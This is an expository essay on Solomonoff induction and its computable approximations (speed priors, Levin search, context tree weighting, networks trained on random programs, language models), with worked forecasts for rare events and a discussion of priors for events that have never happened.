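No finite-state source can follow the powers of two forever, because the gaps between events eventually exceed its number of states. A mixture of such sources may still learn the pattern, depending on its weights. For example, for each m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the hypothesis "events on the first m powers of two, then never again" is a finite-state source that is eventually wrong. If a mixture gives the mth hypothesis a weight of 1/(m(m + 1)), then after m events it assigns probability m/(m + 1) to an event on the next power of two, which approaches certainty as m grows.

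The designer would have to know the pattern already to choose these weights. A designer would more usually halve the weight for each additional state. A machine needs about half a million states to reach day 524,288 in this way, so its weight would be negligible.

### A worked example with powers of two

Suppose a dangerous event happens on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a forecaster looks only at the last ten days. If they were all quiet, the forecast is

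(events + ½)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of earlier days that also followed ten quiet days, and "events" is the number of those days on which the event happened. This is a variant of Laplace's rule that context tree weighting, a data compression method, also uses.

The forecast for day 524,288, which is 2¹⁹, depends on how often the event happened on earlier days that followed ten days without one. There are 524,277 days from day 11 to day 524,287. The first 16, days 11 to 26, don't count because the event on day 8 or day 16 falls within the ten days before them. Each of the 14 events from day 32 to day 262,144 rules out the ten days after it, or 140 days in total. That leaves 524,121 days, and the event happened on 14 of them. The forecast is 14.5/524,122, about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 36,000.

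| Day of event | Earlier days after ten quiet days | Events on those days | Forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 0 | 8.3% | 3.6 bits |
| 1,024 | 947 | 5 | 0.58% | 7.4 bits |
| 32,768 | 32,641 | 10 | 0.032% | 11.6 bits |
| 524,288 | 524,121 | 14 | 0.0028% | 15.1 bits |

During each long quiet spell, the forecast probability of an event keeps falling, so it is lowest on the day the event occurs. Different initial weights would not prevent this, because in any mixture of order-10 Markov sources, each further quiet day after ten quiet ones shifts weight towards the hypotheses that give an event the lowest probability.

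The method greatly overestimates the number of events while giving almost no warning of any of them. Through day 524,288, the forecasts made after ten quiet days add up to 83 expected events, but only 15 happened. These forecasts lose 258 bits in total. A mixture that gave the rule "the event happens when the day number is a power of two" a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 would lose at most 10 bits over the whole record.

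A window of 1,000 days would not solve the problem, because from day 2,048 onwards each event again follows a window with no events in it. Even some machines with unlimited memory can't master this sequence. One example is the *stack automaton*, which stores symbols in a pile and can read any of them, but can add or remove them only at the top. Smith proves that stack automata master only *multilinear* sequences, which consist of an opening string followed by blocks in which the number of repetitions grows by fixed amounts, as in abaabaaab…. The gaps between events therefore can't keep doubling.

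### Are the missed patterns artificial?

One could defend a restricted class by arguing that it misses only contrived patterns. The diagonal sequence supports this defence when the class is rich, because a sequence that defeats a very general predictor must be complex.

A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a list of questions by the computer engineer Wei Dai, makes a similar case from the study of very small programs. The great majority clearly halt or clearly run forever. Difficult cases are rare, but even among machines with only six states, whether some of them halt depends on notoriously hard unsolved problems in mathematics. The commenter's intuition is that approximations to Solomonoff's method above a certain capacity will do fine on most problems. This depends on which problems count as typical, and an adversary can choose an atypical one.

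*Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) describes a game in which a predictor tries to learn a sequence while an evader tries to produce one that the predictor cannot learn. For any time limit, some predictor can learn to predict all evaders that stay within the limit, and some evader can learn to evade all predictors that do. Each winner needs more computing time than the limit allows its opponents. Hibbard calls the game a "computational resources arms race" and reports software experiments which suggest that the same holds for players with modest resources.

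Under some rules, the pursuer has the advantage over the evader. *The IMP game* (2016) analyses a contest in which each player produces a bit, and the pursuer wins if the two bits match. The pursuer has a winning strategy, even though the contest looks symmetric. A defender should therefore not assume that every adaptive opponent is unpredictable. However, a rich hypothesis class does not protect against an opponent who can run the forecaster's model.

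The defence fails for a poor class even without an opponent. Computers that fail to connect to a network commonly double the wait before each new attempt. If the first attempt is on day 1 and the first wait lasts one day, the attempts fall on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Predictors limited to a ten-day window fail on this schedule, although nobody designed it to defeat them. A designer should therefore test a class on simple mechanisms that could plausibly produce the data, such as counters, calendars and doubling delays, before dismissing what it leaves out as artificial.

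### The complaint that computable hypotheses are too few

Wei Dai thinks that even a mixture over everything computable leaves out too much. In the mailing-list message *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that aliens offer to sell us boxes that solve the *halting problem*, which means determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. The aliens provide a free sample, and scientists test it in every way they can think of without finding an error. Many people are ready to buy, but an artificial intelligence that reasons with Solomonoff's prior forbids the purchase because it assigns zero probability to such boxes existing and attributes the correct answers to chance.

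Dai argues that some evidence could convince people that the box is real, so the prior does not fully capture what we mean by induction. Basing the prior on a more powerful computer that contains a halting box does not remove the problem, because that computer has its own halting problem and the new prior gives zero probability to a box that solves it. The diagonal construction likewise works at every level of computability, and Hutter adds that there is no largest class that a limit-computable semimeasure can cover.

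Dai had earlier proposed going straight to the top of the hierarchy by measuring an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory. This description need not be a program. In the 2005 message he reports that this has a problem too, because the resulting prior gives zero probability to a device that can decide the truth of every statement of set theory.

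His later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, generalises the objection using Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define its own truth. Suppose a prior covers everything with a finite description in such a language. A device that decides the truth of every sentence in that language has no finite description in it, so the prior rules the device out. Dai would give the aliens' claim a small positive probability. He wants either a method of induction that does so for every formal language, or a principled reason why the probability should be zero.

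In the discussion under the list, one commenter replied that such a device is inconceivable, because one could create a paradox by asking it about its own answers. Dai answered that the device judges only sentences of the language, which cannot describe the device. The commenter then pointed out that Tarski's theorem also applies to Dai's demand. If we want a method that works for every formal language in a collection, no language in the collection contains the truth predicate for the whole collection. Dai agreed that the problem affects more than attempts to generalise Solomonoff's method. This weakens the objection as a reason to prefer some other formal method, since any rival would face it too.

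Dai's second argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that cannot be named in under twenty words". For any probability distribution P, consider the smallest whole number x whose probability under P is below some extremely small threshold. That description of x is short, so a prior that favours simple things should give x a higher probability than P does.

If P is computable, a program can find such a number, and the argument resembles Hutter's proof about the date of a first event. If P is the universal prior, no program can find x from the description, because estimates of the prior only rise and a low estimate never proves that the true value is low. Commenters therefore replied that the description is not short in Solomonoff's sense, since one can't use it to compute x. Dai responded that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device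 that finds x and shows it to us.

Dai also asks whether the prior describes ideal reasoning or merely works well, how it can apply to conscious perceptions that are not strings of symbols, and what it implies about whether a creator exists. Another of his questions is whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff's method would be "good enough", meaning that it would do as well as any other agent we might build, even if we would not consider its beliefs correct.

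### Forecasting in an uncomputable world

The usual reply to Dai relies on the regret bound, which holds even on an uncomputable sequence. As a commenter on the forum post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* points out, if people's forecasts about the box are computable, M's total log loss exceeds theirs by at most a constant.

Sterkenburg compares this line of thought to Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method can succeed in every possible world, and hoped to show that induction succeeds wherever any method can. Solomonoff's version must assume that all possible methods are computable, which is easier to defend than the assumption that nature is computable. But M is not computable, so by this standard it is not a possible method.

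To assess the reply, we can work out how M would forecast the box's answers. Suppose we ask the box whether each of the first 2²⁰ programs (about a million) halts, in a fixed order. An ordinary computer could answer every question correctly if it knew how many of the programs halt. It would run them all in parallel until that many had stopped, and then answer that the rest never halt. (Legg's complex predictors use a similar count.) Stating the count takes about 20 bits, and stating the size of the list takes about nine more. M's total loss over a million correct answers is therefore at most about 30 bits, plus a constant for the instructions, whereas a forecaster who gives 50% each time loses a million bits.

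So M would predict the box's answers very well, using hypotheses about ordinary computers with a little extra information rather than chance. These computers might need unimaginable amounts of time, but running time does not affect M. The bound on the loss grows by about one bit each time the number of questions doubles. M still gives zero probability to the claim that the box will answer every question correctly forever, so Dai's objection to that remains.

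No finite test could establish the claim. Commenters on the gamma-ray post note that a table of correct answers for all programs up to some enormous length would pass any test we could carry out. One argues that any test is a finite computation, and a longer finite computation could always pass it. In a reply to Dai on the mailing list, Finney (2005) asked how well anyone could test such a box and suggested that the aliens might merely have found a fast algorithm for a large family of hard search problems.

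Another comment on the gamma-ray post uses an example to argue that M can still miss something. The aliens sell us a sheet with 1,000 binary digits and claim they are the first digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a universal computer running a random program will halt. No program can compute these digits beyond a certain point, and they pass every computable test of randomness. Over several generations, mathematicians work out a few of the digits, and all of them match the sheet. According to the comment, M would still give the next digit a 50% chance of matching, while people would come to trust the sheet.

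This is correct only if the sheet is missing from M's record. Once M has the sheet as data, "the next verified digit will match the sheet" is a short computable hypothesis. If it takes 20 more bits to state than the hypothesis that matches are a coin toss, its weight catches up after 20 matches. M then predicts further matches, as people do. The remaining disagreement is about digits nobody will ever verify, because people may hold a true belief about them, while M gives probabilities only for observations. In the same discussion, one participant concluded that M has no beliefs about the external world. Another replied that the programs in the mixture can contain theories about abstract things, including halting boxes.

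The same approach works when the box helps to forecast something else. A commenter on Dai's list describes a computable strategy for predicting when programs will halt. It assigns zero probability of halting to programs that the box labels as running forever and a small probability at each step to the others, then mixes these forecasts with a fallback in case the box's answers are wrong. M includes this strategy and will weight it heavily if it works.

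A much smaller class can also use the box. Suppose the record alternates between an answer from the box and an observation that the answer is supposed to predict. A finite-state source needs only three states to express the rule "trust the box". It is in the first state before each answer, and the answer then moves it to one of the other two, which each predict a different observation. A forecaster limited to finite-state sources can therefore benefit from an uncomputable device, even though, if it halved the weight for each additional state, it would never learn to expect an event on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

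## How computable approximations are built and what each one misses

### Limits on program length and running time

The most direct way to approximate M is to keep its definition and stop the calculation at fixed limits. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) limit programs to L bits, s steps and n printed symbols. A computer can then run every program within these limits and add up the weights of those whose output begins with the record. There are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits, so running each for 1,000 steps takes about two trillion steps, and each additional bit of length doubles that number.

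The totals approach M's values as the limits grow, but any fixed limits miss every pattern that takes more than L bits to program or more than s steps to print. With a fixed time limit, the method also eventually stops producing forecasts, because a program needs at least one step to print each entry. If the limit is 1,000 steps, for example, no program can reproduce a record of 1,001 days.

A search over short programs fails much sooner on random data, because a program counts only if it reproduces the record exactly. Suppose a dangerous event has an independent 1% chance of occurring each day. A typical record of 3,000 days contains about 30 events on patternless dates, and specifying those dates takes about 240 bits. M can handle such a record because its sum includes long inputs that describe the 1% source and then supply these particular dates. A search that stops at 30 bits never reaches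 those inputs, so it finds no program that fits the record, even though the source is very simple.

*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post about induction with limited resources, recommends ignoring most of the data to predict only the important part, and accepting models that are wrong about some of the past. People already do both. A hypothesis's weight then depends on the probability that it and a model of the noise together assign to the record. A simple rule can beat chance if it is a *coarse-graining* of the true process, meaning that it follows only some of the process's properties, such as a river's average level over a week. But someone has to decide what counts as noise, and a noise model that treats single extreme readings as gauge faults would discard the observations that matter most for forecasting floods.

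### Levin search

*Levin search* gives shorter programs more time, instead of applying one time limit to all programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a version that proceeds in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 3, for example, each one-bit program gets four steps, each two-bit program gets two, and each three-bit program gets one. The next phase doubles these allowances and adds the four-bit programs.

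A program finishes by phase i if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps finishes in phase 20, and so does a 15-bit program that takes 32 steps. The *Kt complexity* of x is the smallest such sum for any program that prints x. It is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that counts running time as well as length.

Nobody has to set a time limit beforehand, and the search eventually finds every program that prints the record, but it tries many failing programs along the way. By the end of phase 20, it has taken about 40 million steps to find a program that runs for about a thousand. A 50-bit program with the same running time finishes in phase 60, after about 1.4 × 10²⁰ steps, or 4,300 years at a billion steps per second. Fifty bits is about six letters of ordinary text, so in practice the search cannot find patterns of even moderate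 length unless someone chooses a programming language in which they are short.

### Speed priors

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a predictor, the *speed prior*. Like M, it adds up the weights of all programs that print a record, but it gives slow programs less weight. Up to a constant factor, each program contributes 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time. Filan and colleagues propose a variant, S_Kt, in which each program contributes 2^(−length) divided by its running time.

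Suppose two programs print the same record. Program A is 20 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion). Program B is 40 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | A, by a factor of about a million |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁰ | A, by a factor of about a thousand |
| S_Kt | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | B, by a factor of about a thousand |

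Penalizing running time adds only modestly to the loss if the pattern is easy to compute. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n entries in n² steps. S_Kt then gives the record a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so its total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log n bits. This bound is about 120 bits after 1,000 days and 140 after a million.

Filan and colleagues prove error bounds for sources whose probabilities a program can calculate in *polynomial time*, meaning in fewer steps than some fixed power of n, the length of the record. If the source is deterministic, the number of wrong guesses that S_Kt makes grows no faster than log n. If it is random, the expected number of extra errors, compared with a predictor that knows the source, grows no faster than √(n log n). For Schmidhuber's prior they prove only the deterministic case, and they suspect that the random case fails. His prior penalizes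 a program's length twice. A record of n coin tosses takes about n bits to specify, so the second penalty could add a bit for every toss, and their proof would then guarantee nothing.

Even log n errors may be too many when the events are rare. If events occur on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the number of events by day n also grows like log n, so this bound alone does not rule out missing every one of them.

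Both priors are computable, but computing them takes an enormous number of steps. Filan and colleagues' algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes roughly 2²ⁿ steps for an n-day record, or about a trillion for 20 days and 10⁶⁰ for 100 days. S_Kt takes far longer to compute because it gives more weight to long programs that run quickly, and the algorithm has to add up a great many of them. For some ten-day records it needs more than 20,000 phases, and the last phase alone takes more than 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

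No algorithm can calculate either prior in polynomial time. If one could, the prior's diagonal sequence would also take only polynomial time to generate, so the prior would make only about log n errors on it instead of one every day. Filan and colleagues point out that M and both speed priors share this limit, because each predicts every sequence in some class and therefore cannot itself belong to that class. They also find that if the record comes from a polynomial-time program, calculating the forecasts of Schmidhuber's prior along it takes only polynomial time.

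Speed priors fail on patterns that are slow to compute. If no program can print the first n entries in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, S_Kt gives those entries a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ before rescaling, which is no better than tossing a coin, however short the program is. An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but the user must choose the power of n in advance, and the method may fail on any source that needs a higher power.

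### Adding hypotheses when the old ones fail

Bounded search tries a huge number of programs from the start, and most of them fail within days. In *Just-in-time Bayesianism*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere proposes starting with a few hypotheses and updating their weights as usual. If they all predict badly, he would look for others and recalculate the weights from the whole record. He compares this to just-in-time compilation, in which a computer translates a program into machine code while running it instead of beforehand.

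In Sempere's example, someone considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands tails two thirds of the time or one third of the time. If it always lands tails, the first hypothesis soon has nearly all the weight, but it still gives tails a probability of two thirds. After ten tosses its weight is 99.9%, although it gave ten tails in a row a probability of just 1.7%. The weights only measure how well the hypotheses do relative to each other, so the forecaster has to check how improbable the record is under each one to notice that both are wrong. Sempere does not specify how badly a list of hypotheses must fail before the search for new ones begins, and he acknowledges that he has not explained where new ones come from.

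Sempere suggests that the method might let a forecaster safely ignore small probabilities at first. Someone who has dismissed the possibility of a world war could add it to their hypotheses as tensions rise. He notes that there may be time for this if the chance of war rises continuously beforehand. The method reacts too late to an event without warning signs. "Nothing ever happens" predicts every quiet day perfectly, so a forecaster who starts with that hypothesis has no reason to look for another until the first disaster.

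Afterwards the forecast may stay too high for a long time. In another of Sempere's examples, a dog bites a man who had thought dogs were harmless. The man looks for new hypotheses and finds Laplace's rule, which says that after one bite in n encounters, the chance of a bite in the next encounter is 2/(n + 2). This is 20% after eight encounters, and ten more without a bite only reduce it to 10%. Bayes' rule does not determine how much weight the man should give the new hypothesis, because he thought of it only after the bite.

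In *A computable version of Solomonoff induction*, Sempere gives an algorithm that lists all programs and keeps a set of those that have reproduced the record so far. Each day it discards the programs that predicted the wrong entry. If none are left, it moves down the list to the next program that reproduces the whole record. Every program ahead of the first correct one eventually makes a mistake and is discarded. The algorithm therefore settles on the correct program after finitely many days, but the forecaster cannot tell when this has happened.

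The forecast probability of a 1 is the share of programs in the set that predict it. Suppose the list begins "always 0", "always 1", "alternate 0 and 1", "a 1 every fourth day", and the record is 0001. Through day 3 the set contains only "always 0", so the forecast probability of an event on day 4 is 0%. When the event happens, the algorithm rejects the first three programs and predicts perfectly from then on. Sempere points out that just before the algorithm reaches the right program, it can give the correct next entry a probability of zero, which makes the log loss infinite.

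His remedy is to require several programs that fit the record, as many as time and memory allow. This improves the probabilities but delays finding the right program. It works only if some of the programs make different predictions for the next day. A set containing only "always 0" and "a 1 every thousandth day" still assigns zero probability to the event on day 4. If the events are partly random, the algorithm never settles, because every program in the set has to reproduce them exactly.

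Some programs never produce an output, and the basic algorithm could wait for one of them forever. Sempere therefore gives each program a time limit, sets aside those that exceed it, and raises the limit when no remaining program matches the record. The algorithm then always produces a forecast, because for any finite record some program prints it and continues. But the algorithm is now a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction yields a computable record that it never learns to predict. Although the program that generates this record is on the algorithm's list, it has to compute the algorithm's own forecasts and never produces its output within the time limit. Sempere's proof of convergence therefore holds only if the correct program is fast enough to finish within the limit.

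### Context tree weighting

*Context tree weighting*, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, is a mixture of Markov sources in which each day's probabilities depend on at most the previous D days. A computer can calculate this mixture exactly, without the search.

Each hypothesis is a *suffix tree*, which groups days by the entries that came just before them. The simplest tree puts every day in one group and uses a single probability. Another tree splits the days by whether the previous day's entry was 0 or 1, and each branch can end there or split again on the entry from the day before that, going back at most D days. Within each group, the probability comes from applying the counting rule from the powers-of-two example, (events + ½)/(n + 1), to the earlier days in that group.

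With D = 1 there are only two trees, and each starts with half the weight. Suppose the record is 01010101 and the entry before it was a 1. The tree without questions has counts of four 0s and four 1s. The tree with a question about yesterday has counts of four 0s after a 1 and four 1s after a 0. For four identical entries in a row, the counting rule gives a probability of ½ × ¾ × ⅚ × ⅞, or about 0.273. The second tree has two such sets of four, so it gives the record a probability of 0.273², or about 0.075.

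| | No questions | Asks about yesterday | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 50% | 50% | |
| Probability of the record | 0.0011 | 0.0748 | 0.0379 |
| Weight after | 1.4% | 98.6% | |
| Forecast of a 1 on day 9 | 50% | 10% | 10.6% |

After eight days the mixture has almost found the alternation that Laplace's rule never detects.

For larger D, the same averaging takes place wherever a tree could ask another question. Each such point, or *node*, corresponds to a string of recent entries, and its probability is

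P(node) = ½ P(stop) + ½ P(node with an earlier 0) × P(node with an earlier 1)

P(stop) is the probability the counting rule gives to all the entries that followed this string. The last two factors come from the nodes whose strings go one day further back. At depth D there are no more questions, so P(node) = P(stop). The probability at the first node is the mixture's probability for the whole record.

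There are 5 trees of depth up to two, 677 of depth up to four and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth up to ten. Each new entry changes only the nodes that match the days just before it, so averaging over all the trees of depth up to ten takes 11 node updates a day.

Each question and each decision to stop halves a tree's weight, so a tree with two questions and three end points starts with a weight of at least 1/32. This adds at most 5 bits of regret, and learning the probability at each end point adds at most another ½ log n + 1 bits. Over 1,000 days, the mixture loses at most 23 bits more than this tree would with the best possible probabilities. Grau-Moya and colleagues use context tree weighting as a benchmark because no predictor does better on average when the data come from randomly chosen trees of this kind. They add that it is universal only for Markov sources.

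The method misses anything that depends on entries more than D days back, such as a pattern of events on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It is also slow to learn patterns that skip recent days. If the chance of an event depends only on whether one happened seven days earlier, the tree must still branch on the six days in between, which splits the rule into 128 cases. A record of 1,000 days then provides an average of about eight days for learning each case.

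Joel Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting to approximate AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI uses a universal mixture to forecast the observations and rewards that would follow each possible course of action, and chooses the best one. Veness and colleagues replaced the universal mixture with context trees and simulated a sample of possible futures instead of considering all of them. The resulting agent bases its predictions only on recent history, up to the depth of its trees. If one step of action, observation and reward takes 12 bits to record, a tree of depth 96 covers only eight steps. The agent then can't learn that an action causes harm nine steps later, unless something in between still shows that it took the action.

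### Neural networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to make a neural network do M's averaging without giving it a list of hypotheses. Suppose we repeatedly draw a hypothesis at random according to its prior weight, generate a record from it, and have the network forecast each entry. The mixture's forecasts have the lowest average log loss, so a network that reaches this minimum forecasts exactly as the mixture does. If the records are the outputs of a universal computer fed with coin tosses, the mixture is M.

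In the experiment, the team generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network in three sizes. These included the *transformer*, the design behind current language models, which uses all earlier entries at each step, and the *LSTM*, an older design that reads one entry at a time and carries a summary forward. For comparison, the team also trained networks on data from random context trees and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

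On the context-tree data, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched context tree weighting, which is optimal there. On the output of random programs, all the networks had a lower loss than a rough upper bound for Solomonoff's method, which the team calculated from the programs' lengths. Larger networks generally did better. Transformers trained only on random programs did slightly better than before on the algorithmic tasks, so some of what they learned was useful there too. Results were poor on records of 1,024 entries, four times the length used in training. The transformers failed on these, and the LSTMs did best.

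A perfectly trained network would only reproduce the mixture that generated its training data. In this experiment that was M with limits on time, memory and output, so the network would miss whatever those limits exclude. The amount of training data is a further limit. The networks saw 64 million records, so a program that random sampling produces once in a trillion attempts almost certainly never appeared. M's regret on such a program is still bounded at about 40 bits. The network has no such bound and can learn the program's pattern only by generalising from other patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their networks share M's universality.

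### Language models as approximations

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested that language models, which can learn a new task from a few examples, might already roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) proposed the stronger hypothesis that transformers approximate it more closely than other predictors do. Later work has mostly weakened the case.

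A low loss does not establish that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a model can compress data well by exploiting statistical repetition, without giving strings probabilities that reflect the lengths of the programs that print them. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a compressor that looks for repeated passages can barely shorten them. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) adds that there is no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff's method, and that M's convergence theorem does not automatically apply to transformers.

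Other work looks at which functions networks favour before training. Mingard and colleagues (2025) set the parameters of small networks at random and found that the resulting functions tended to have short descriptions under a common compression algorithm. They considered this qualitatively similar to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be significant but objects to the comparison. In his view, the finding identifies one particular bias of these networks, and researchers still have to work out which kinds of data that bias suits.

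The choice of training data also affects what a model can predict. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images and sound, and found that the models could compress several kinds of data well but generally did poorly on kinds they had not seen in training. They note that large language models transfer better, so the weakness may be partly due to the models' small size.

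Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much prediction error imperfect training can add. They assume that a network's average log loss for a whole record is within η bits of the mixture's. Averaged over all hypotheses by prior weight, the network's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.7η. For a single hypothesis with prior weight w, the excess can be on the order of η/w. A source that takes K bits to describe has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ under a universal prior, so the excess can grow like η × 2ᴷ.

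To prove that this can happen, they start with a deterministic source whose opening record has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. They then change the network so that it forecasts 50% every day for the 10,000 days after this record, and leave its other forecasts alone. The changed forecasts add at most 10,000 bits of loss in total, but only in one case in a million, so the average total loss rises by at most 0.01 bits, which an average score would hardly reveal. If this source generates the actual data, however, the network's forecasts are worthless for those 27 years, while the mixture soon learns to predict almost perfectly.

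The construction proves that such a network is possible but does not show how often training produces one. Li and Teng report using AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checking and revising them. They also consider networks trained on a finite number of records. Such a network may give zero probability to an event that never appeared in training, which can make its expected excess log loss infinite.

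Li and Teng show that adding training data from an important family of sources can limit the network's error on that family. If a fraction λ of the training records comes from the family, the network's average error on it exceeds the ideal by at most the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was originally. If η and λ are both 0.01, the second term is 1. The trainer has to know which family to add data from, so this doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

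The choice of universal computer matters here too. If a developer trains a network on random programs for one universal computer and tests it on random programs for another, and translating between them takes c bits, the bound on the excess error contains a term of order 4ᶜη. For c = 10, that multiplies η by about a million. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal form of this kind of training as a mixture over universal computers whose weights change as data arrive, and states that this ideal is as uncomputable as M.

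### Logical uncertainty about M's forecast

Another proposal is to leave M as it is and treat its forecast as an unknown number. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about questions that mathematics already settles, such as the last digit of the 10¹⁰⁰th prime number. Nobody has calculated that digit, but every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so it's reasonable to give each of those digits a 25% probability. M's forecast for tomorrow is also a definite number that nobody can calculate. A forecaster could assign probabilities to its possible values and use the average. If M's forecast is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the average is 10.5%. This would be one way to follow Neth's suggestion that approximations could be used to estimate M's probabilities.

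Those probabilities are hard to find. For the prime number, a forecaster can narrow down the possible answers by proving some of them impossible, because there is a short proof. But M's forecast depends on the behaviour of a vast number of programs, and searching for proofs about them is no easier than running them. An approximate predictor could also learn the probabilities by training on mathematical problems whose answers are known, but its designer would have to choose which hypotheses about mathematics to include. And if a program can carry out the averaging, the result is another computable predictor with a diagonal sequence of its own.

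## What probability to give an event that has never happened

After n quiet days, the observed frequency of a dangerous event is 0/n. A forecaster who uses this frequency as the probability for the next day suffers an infinite log loss if the event happens, and no later success can make up for it. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, that finite experience cannot justify certainty. In data compression this difficulty is called the *zero-frequency problem*. According to *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, the common treatment is to put a Bayesian prior on the possible chances of the event, which keeps every forecast above zero. After 1,000 quiet days, the choice among the priors below can change the next day's forecast from 9% to 1 in a million.

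### Two counting rules

Laplace's rule is a mixture over all constant daily chances. Let θ be the chance of the event on any day, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. Each θ gives n quiet days a probability of (1 − θ)ⁿ, and the average over all θ is

P(n quiet days) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1)

After n quiet days, the probability of another is P(n + 1 quiet days)/P(n quiet days) = (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability that the event happens the next day is 1/(n + 2).

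The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which context tree weighting uses, starts from a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). This puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1. The forecast after n quiet days is the average of θ under the updated weights, J/I, where

I = ∫₀¹ θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(n − 1/2) dθ

J = ∫₀¹ θ^(1/2) (1 − θ)^(n − 1/2) dθ

Integration by parts gives (2n + 1)J = I − J, so the forecast J/I is 1/(2n + 2). After 1,000 quiet days this is 1 in 2,002, compared with 1 in 1,002 for Laplace's rule. A context tree mixture also gives 1/(2n + 2) if the days before the record were quiet too, because every tree then puts all n days in one group.

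*Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reports that, when outcomes are independent, the bound on the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's average error is half the bound for Laplace's rule, and that no predictor can do much better on every such source. Over a million days without the event, the total log loss is 19.9 bits under Laplace's rule and 10.8 bits under the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. If the event happens the next day, that day's loss is one bit higher under the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule.

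Both priors are meant to express ignorance, and Martin and colleagues ask why they should then disagree. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces the trouble to the way we describe the problem. If all values of √θ are equally likely, instead of all values of θ, the forecast is 1/(2n + 3). The number of categories matters even more. Suppose the record distinguishes 100 kinds of dangerous event, none of which has happened. Laplace's rule for several categories gives each kind 1/(n + 101), so after 1,000 quiet days the chance of some dangerous event tomorrow is 100/1,101, or 9%. (How much to reserve for kinds that nobody has listed is a further question.)

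*A Natural Law of Succession* notes that critics have criticized Laplace's rule both for giving novel events too much probability and for giving them too little. In one of its examples, a generator produces 32-bit numbers uniformly. After 2³² − 1 outputs, the rule gives any number that hasn't yet appeared a probability of 1/(2³³ − 1), about half of its true chance.

Martin and colleagues prefer to grade each possible chance of an event by how compatible it is with the record, rather than assign the possible chances probabilities that add up to one. After ten days without an event, their 95% set contains every daily chance from 0 to 26.7%. The range is wide because ten days can show so little, but someone who has to set an insurance premium or decide on an evacuation still needs to pick a number from it.

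### From one day to a lifetime

Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next k days are all quiet is

P(n + k quiet days)/P(n quiet days) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

For k = n, the probability of no event is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), slightly more than one half. So whether the record covers a week or a thousand years, the rule gives almost even odds of at least one event in the next period of the same length. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives about 29%, because the probability it assigns to n quiet days is close to 1/√(πn).

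As k grows, (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) shrinks to zero, so the claim "it never happens" has probability zero however long the record is. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) calls this *probability dilution*. For example, after 10,000 sunrises, Laplace's rule gives probability 0.9999 to another sunrise tomorrow but zero to the sun rising forever. This happens because a uniform prior gives zero weight to each single value of θ, including θ = 0, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero. It can only confirm nearby claims, such as that θ is very small. After a million quiet days, Laplace's mixture gives probability 99.995% to the daily chance being below 1 in 100,000.

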